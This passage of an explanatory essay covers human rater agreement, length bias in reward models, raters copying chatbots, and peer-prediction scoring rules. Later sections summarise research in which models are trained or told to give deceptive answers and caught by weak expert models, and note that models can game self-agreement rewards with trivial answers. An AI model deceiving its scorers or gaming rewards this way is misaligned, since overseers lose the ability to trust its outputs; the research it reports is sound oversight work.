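Now suppose that on 30% of items, all the raters follow a cue unrelated to quality, such as length, so they always agree but are right only half the time. Overall agreement rises to 0.7 × 68% + 0.3 × 100% = 77.6%, while the majority's accuracy falls to 0.7 × 94.2% + 0.3 × 50% = 80.9%. The company would see agreement improve by nearly 10 percentage points while the labels became 13 points less accurate. Hiring more raters would barely help, because accuracy could never exceed 85%.

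Random and shared rater mistakes affect a reward model differently because the model learns which features predict the reply raters will choose. Random mistakes favour no particular feature, so over many comparisons they only make preferences look weaker. A shared mistake always favours the same feature, and the reward model can't distinguish that pattern from a real preference.

Suppose the company collects many comparisons between a longer and a shorter reply, and raters judge 70% of them carefully. The table shows how often the shorter reply wins if raters flip a coin for the other 30%, and how often it wins if they choose the longer reply instead.

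| Share of careful raters who prefer the shorter reply | Recorded share if 30% of choices are coin flips | Recorded share if 30% of choices follow length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 56% |
| 65% | 60.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |

Suppose 30% of raters don't read the replies carefully. If they choose by coin flip, the reply that most careful raters prefer still wins more often. If they always choose the longer reply, a shorter one wins more often only when more than 71% of careful raters prefer it. When the two replies are equally good, the longer one wins 65% of the time, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model will score it about 0.6 points higher. More data would make that estimate more precise but would not move it closer to the correct difference of zero.

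Training then makes the error worse. If extra length raises a reply's score, training rewards the language model for adding length even where it doesn't improve the reply. The raters went by length in only 30% of comparisons, but the trained model could add it to almost every reply.

Some raters in NVIDIA's data may have shared a habit. Scores from Scale AI's raters, who judged general, scientific and programming questions, clustered around 2 and −2, meaning that one reply was clearly better. Scores from raters at another company, Translated, who judged prompts in other languages, clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, though they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A habit of exaggerating would do limited harm, because it wouldn't change which reply raters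 preferred. But if a supplier taught all its raters to favour a certain format, they would agree closely and the reward model would learn to favour that format too.

Some evidence suggests that reward models rely on style. RM-Bench tests whether they can recognise a correct reply when a wrong one looks more impressive. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that the best earlier reward model answered 70.1% of the benchmark's questions correctly, but only 56.1% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on NVIDIA's new data reached 82.4% overall, so better data seems to help. These scores don't show where the reliance on style came from. Raters may have favoured style themselves, or the reward model may have learned to favour length because the better replies happened to be longer.

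Tests of reward models can contain such patterns too. In RewardBench, an older test, the correct replies to mathematics questions put the answer in a box, while the wrong ones put it under a heading. A reward model could score well by learning to prefer boxed answers, without checking any mathematics.

A company can test for a particular cue by changing only that cue, for instance by padding a reply with sentences that add nothing and seeing whether the score rises. To find out whether the raters are responsible, it can show them the same padded replies. But it has to suspect a cue before it can test for it, and high agreement between raters gives it no reason to suspect one.

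## Raters who use language models, and models as raters

A company has good reason to suspect that raters use a chatbot's opinion as a shared cue. A rater can paste a reply and the guidelines into a chatbot and submit whatever label it returns. Two strangers who do this with the same chatbot will nearly always agree, without communicating or reading anything.

Suppose the chatbot labels 80% of replies correctly, as careful raters do in the running example, gives everyone the same label for the same reply, and makes mistakes unrelated to the raters' own. If all raters copy it, they agree on every shared reply and mark 26% of replies "harmful". Under correlated agreement, they then average 1 − 0.615 = 0.385 points, compared with 0.065 for honest raters.

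Copying the chatbot is also profitable when nobody else does it. Its labels, unlike the word "however", are correlated with harm, so a lone copier averages 0.065 points against honest peers, as much as a careful reader, without the effort. Careful rating is then no longer an equilibrium. If the chatbot is right only 70% of the time, a lone copier still averages 0.043 points, so the requester has to pay about $4.60 per point instead of $1.54 to make careful reading the better choice.

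A company that was happy with a chatbot's labels could get them without hiring raters. Companies hire several raters per item partly because people make different mistakes, and if five raters copy the same chatbot label, the result is no more accurate than one copy. And if a company wants to know which reply people prefer, it can't learn that from copied answers.

Golden questions offer limited protection against raters who use chatbots, because they need clear answers, and a chatbot is most likely to get questions with clear answers right. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) notes that language models can pass the usual attention and comprehension checks in surveys, arguably better than people.

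### How common it is

In an early study from 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise a text. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

Xu and Malkin ran a more ordinary survey, about privacy and drones, with 250 people in July and August 2025. They looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted answers, and suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone they recruited had an approval rate above 98% on their platform. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

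They also tried to discourage AI use. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected cases. But the comparison group also had 50 people, so the request can have prevented at most about four cases, a difference that could be due to chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the answers got worse.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect such data in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had noticed some that came from a chatbot. That figure doesn't measure how many workers used one. About a third of the 44 said one sign was high similarity between different workers' answers, which a rule that pays for agreement would have rewarded.

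*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, provides the most direct evidence about AI training. Cox found that several contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people, had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said they saw people do it "all the time", and another shared what they presented as their own termination letter. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches. Cox relied on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so the article establishes that the practice exists but not how common it is.

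According to Cox, reviewers on these projects look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. An internal document forbids them to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, or to tell raters which signs raised suspicion. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so reviewers have no wording to check when a rater just clicks on the better of two replies.

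HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises similar accounts that other trainers gave to New Scientist. One said that only the most careless people get caught. Another started using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, then found it easier to run everything through one. Strict quality checks may therefore push some conscientious raters towards the same cue.

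Cox also spoke to someone who had worked for various AI companies and had either chosen replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If most peers were careful, a rater who always picked the worse reply would lose points under correlated agreement but earn full pay under a rule based on mutual information.

### Paying for agreement beyond the chatbot's answer

If the requester knows which cue raters might use, it can stop paying for agreement on that cue. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt correlated agreement to do this:

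1. The requester asks a chatbot to label the replies, and sorts them into groups by its answer.
2. It picks a bonus reply that Ann and Ben both judged, and a penalty reply from the same group that Ben judged.
3. Ann earns a point if her answer to the bonus reply matches Ben's answer to it, and loses a point if it matches his answer to the penalty reply.

With more than two possible answers, a pair of answers x and y counts as a match if it occurs more often than chance among replies to which the chatbot gave the answer z:

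P(x, y | z) − P(x | z) P(y | z) > 0.

An honest rater's average score is the sum of these positive differences within each group, weighted by how common the group is.

If every rater copies the same label from the chatbot, they all give the same answer to every reply in a group. Ann always gains a point on the bonus reply and loses it on the penalty reply, so copying earns nothing. Honest raters still earn something, because the chatbot's label doesn't fully determine whether a reply is harmful. In the running example, 31% of the replies that the chatbot labels "harmful" really are harmful, and honest raters average 0.153 points on that group. They average 0.019 on the replies it labels "safe". Overall they average 0.054 points, not much below the 0.065 they earn under ordinary correlated agreement, so the requester has to pay about $1.86 per point to cover 10 cents of effort.

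The rule doesn't punish a rater for agreeing with the chatbot on a particular reply. With honest peers, the expected scores are:

| Rater's honest judgement | Chatbot labels the reply "harmful" | Chatbot labels the reply "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| "Safe" | 0.12 | 0.01 |

All four scores are positive, and giving the other answer would turn each into a loss of the same size. A rater who knows the chatbot's label therefore has no reason to contradict it just to look independent.

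But a rater who honestly reaches the chatbot's answer on every reply will score zero, just like someone who copied it, so a company shouldn't treat a low score as proof of cheating. The rule pays for what raters add to the chatbot's answers, so careful work earns little on tasks the chatbot does well. If the raters and the chatbot were each right 99% of the time, honest raters would average 0.018 points, compared with 0.173 under ordinary correlated agreement. A company can reasonably pay less for judgements it could have got from a chatbot.

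### When the requester's copy of the answer is imperfect

Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so the label a rater gets may differ from the requester's. Suppose the chatbot has a usual answer for each reply but departs from it 5% of the time, independently for each person who asks. Raters who all copy the chatbot will still share information about its usual answer that the requester's single label doesn't capture. They average 0.073 points under the new rule, while honest raters average 0.056. A lone copier among honest peers earns 0.014, so honesty can still be an equilibrium, but it is no longer the best-paid one. The requester can narrow the gap by asking the chatbot several times and sorting replies by its most common answer.

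Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first covers every strategy, including those that blend a rater's own judgement with the chatbot's. It requires that, once the requester's label is known, a rater's chatbot label adds almost no information about the truth or about other raters' chatbot labels. This requirement is strict: if the remaining dependences are all the same size, the guarantee applies to the running example only when each is below about 0.4 percentage points.

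The second guarantee covers simpler strategies, in which a rater judges some replies honestly and guesses or copies on the rest. It requires that, conditional on the requester's label, two honest answers share more information than two copied answers do, and more than a copied answer and an honest one do.

The researchers tested these assumptions on real human labels for offensive comments and for preferences between chatbot replies, using five language models as the chatbot. The first set of assumptions generally failed. Even two answers from the same model stayed correlated after the researchers controlled for a third. The second assumption generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. On one task, GPT-4's answers initially shared more information with human answers than two human experts' answers shared with each other. After the researchers controlled for a separate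 set of GPT-4 answers, the experts' answers shared much more information with each other than GPT-4's shared with human answers. The correction was often much weaker when the requester used a different model.

Zhang and colleagues regard blended strategies as complex and impractical, and closer to malice than to laziness. This may be too optimistic, because the trainer who used a chatbot to check her own work was blending her own judgment with the chatbot's, and so is a rater who overrules the chatbot only when it seems obviously wrong.

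They also tested whether the scores could expose cheats. They replaced some real raters with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer, then calculated how often a randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat. On the preference data, this happened 85% of the time under the new rule and 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. In the least favourable tenth of simulated crowds, the rate was 77% or lower under the new rule and 43% or lower, which is below chance, under ordinary correlated agreement. On comments that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, the new rule's average advantage was only one or two percentage points.

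In most cases the requester needed chatbot labels for only half of the items to beat ordinary correlated agreement. But some real raters scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had also cheated or had received harder items. The tests involved no payments, so they show how well the scores sort raters, but not whether anyone would work harder. The strongest model tested was GPT-4, from 2023. Raters now have much better chatbots, and the rule has less left to reward as chatbots get closer to human judgement.

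### Using a language model to score written reviews

The rules so far need a short list of possible answers. Two written reviews are almost never identical, so the requester can't count matches or look up how often a pair of reviews occurs. A language model can fill the gap, because it assigns a probability to any text. To score Ann's review, the requester measures how much it helps the model to predict Ben's:

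score = ln P(Ben's review | Ann's review) − ln P(Ben's review).

The same formula works for simple labels. In the running example, if Ann says "harmful", the probability that Ben says so rises from 26% to 38.5%. She scores 0.39 if he does and −0.18 if he doesn't. Honest raters average 0.0135, which is the Shannon mutual information between their judgements.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) cites *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu et al., 2024) as an earlier use of language models for peer prediction in peer review.

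Raters can share many more cues in text than in a pair of labels. If Ann and Ben both begin by summarising the work under review, Ann's summary will help predict Ben's, even if neither has judged the work's quality. The requester can again subtract what it already knows by giving the model a summary before it makes either prediction. Repeating the summary then adds little to the score. In an extension of their method, Zhang and colleagues instead use GPT-4 to convert each review into 19 numbers that the requester can compare.

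The score also depends on the model's understanding. If a reviewer finds a subtle error and the model can't relate it to the other review, the finding may add nothing to the score.

### Peer prediction among models

Qiu and colleagues apply the same formula to answers that language models write, aiming to evaluate and train models on questions where no reliable judge is available. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer, and the source's score is the difference. Every participating model takes a turn as source and as target.

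The "expert" can be much weaker than the models it helps to score, because it only has to predict text, not decide which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium scores higher. A second theorem relaxes this assumption when there are many models with varied beliefs, but a model may then gain slightly by lying.

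In the training experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to give deceptive answers. They then had several copies of a model answer each question, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. Training the deceptive model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, using direct preference optimization, restored most of the accuracy it had lost. This worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly. The researchers used the correct answers to the questions only to measure the results.

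With peer prediction, deception was easier to detect when the gap in size between the expert and the participants was larger. The method still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Direct judgements were less accurate than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the participants were 5 to 20 times as large as the model judging them. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference to its predictions. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and receives a lower score.

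The largest model in the paper, with 405 billion parameters, appears only in a test of whether bigger models earn higher scores, which they generally did. The main deception tests used participants with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the deceptive models had been told to deceive. The researchers also tried a model that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people, and found a similar pattern.

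The results varied from expert to expert. In one comparison, an expert with 1.5 billion parameters gave the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on 77% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert from the same family did so on only 44%. Peer prediction scores predicted correct answers best when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters. When the expert had 7 billion, wrong answers tended to get higher scores, and direct judgement worked better. A company would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose an expert, much as it needs trusted answers to check human raters.

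Across groups of questions, the correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

The method also works less well when many of the models are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models earned more than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorems don't cover collusion between models. Like the guarantees for human raters, they also don't cover shared cues.

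### Training a model on its own majority answer

Output agreement also has a counterpart in model training. A developer can have a model answer the same question many times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the attempts that match it. This needs no raters or ground truth, but it compares each attempt only with other attempts by the same model.

Such training makes the answers more consistent whether or not the majority is right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, and always gives the same wrong answer when it misses a particular question. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, and two attempts at the same question agree about 59% of the time. If training makes it always give its majority answer, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy falls to 50%, because the model no longer gives the correct answers that used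 to be in the minority.

If the first kind of question made up 80% of the total, accuracy would rise from 73% to 80%. Agreement is 100% in both cases, so the developer can't use it alone to tell them apart.

The model could also learn to agree with itself without solving anything, such as by answering zero every time. Subtracting agreement between different questions would remove the reward for doing this, but it wouldn't stop the model from always answering with the first number in the question, which is a shared cue like the word "however". Qiu and colleagues add that majority voting suits only questions with short answers, because long arguments are rarely identical.

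### What models and human raters have in common

Models, like people, can earn a high score through a shared mistake, but independent answers are harder to get from models. Ten copies of one model, or ten models trained on much the same text, may repeat the same misconception, and each repetition makes the others easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues tested for one form of this problem by mixing models from different families and balancing the numbers of honest and deceptive ones. Weak experts still did well, so the method doesn't merely reward answers that resemble the majority. But models from different families can still share errors learned from the same sources.

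Models are easier to experiment on than human raters. A developer can replace one model's honest answer with a deceptive one, hold every other answer fixed, and see how that model's score changes. The developer can't repeat a person's week of rating with only one answer changed. The developer also doesn't have to pay a model for the tedium of reading, so a score difference too small to motivate a person can still guide training.

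Success with models is weak evidence that a payment rule would work on people. Most of the models in Qiu and colleagues' tests had never trained on the scores, so they had no chance to learn how to exploit them. Human raters who are paid by their scores every week do have that chance. Human raters have an advantage over models because they can bring different experience and make different mistakes, but they lose much of that advantage if they all consult the same chatbot.
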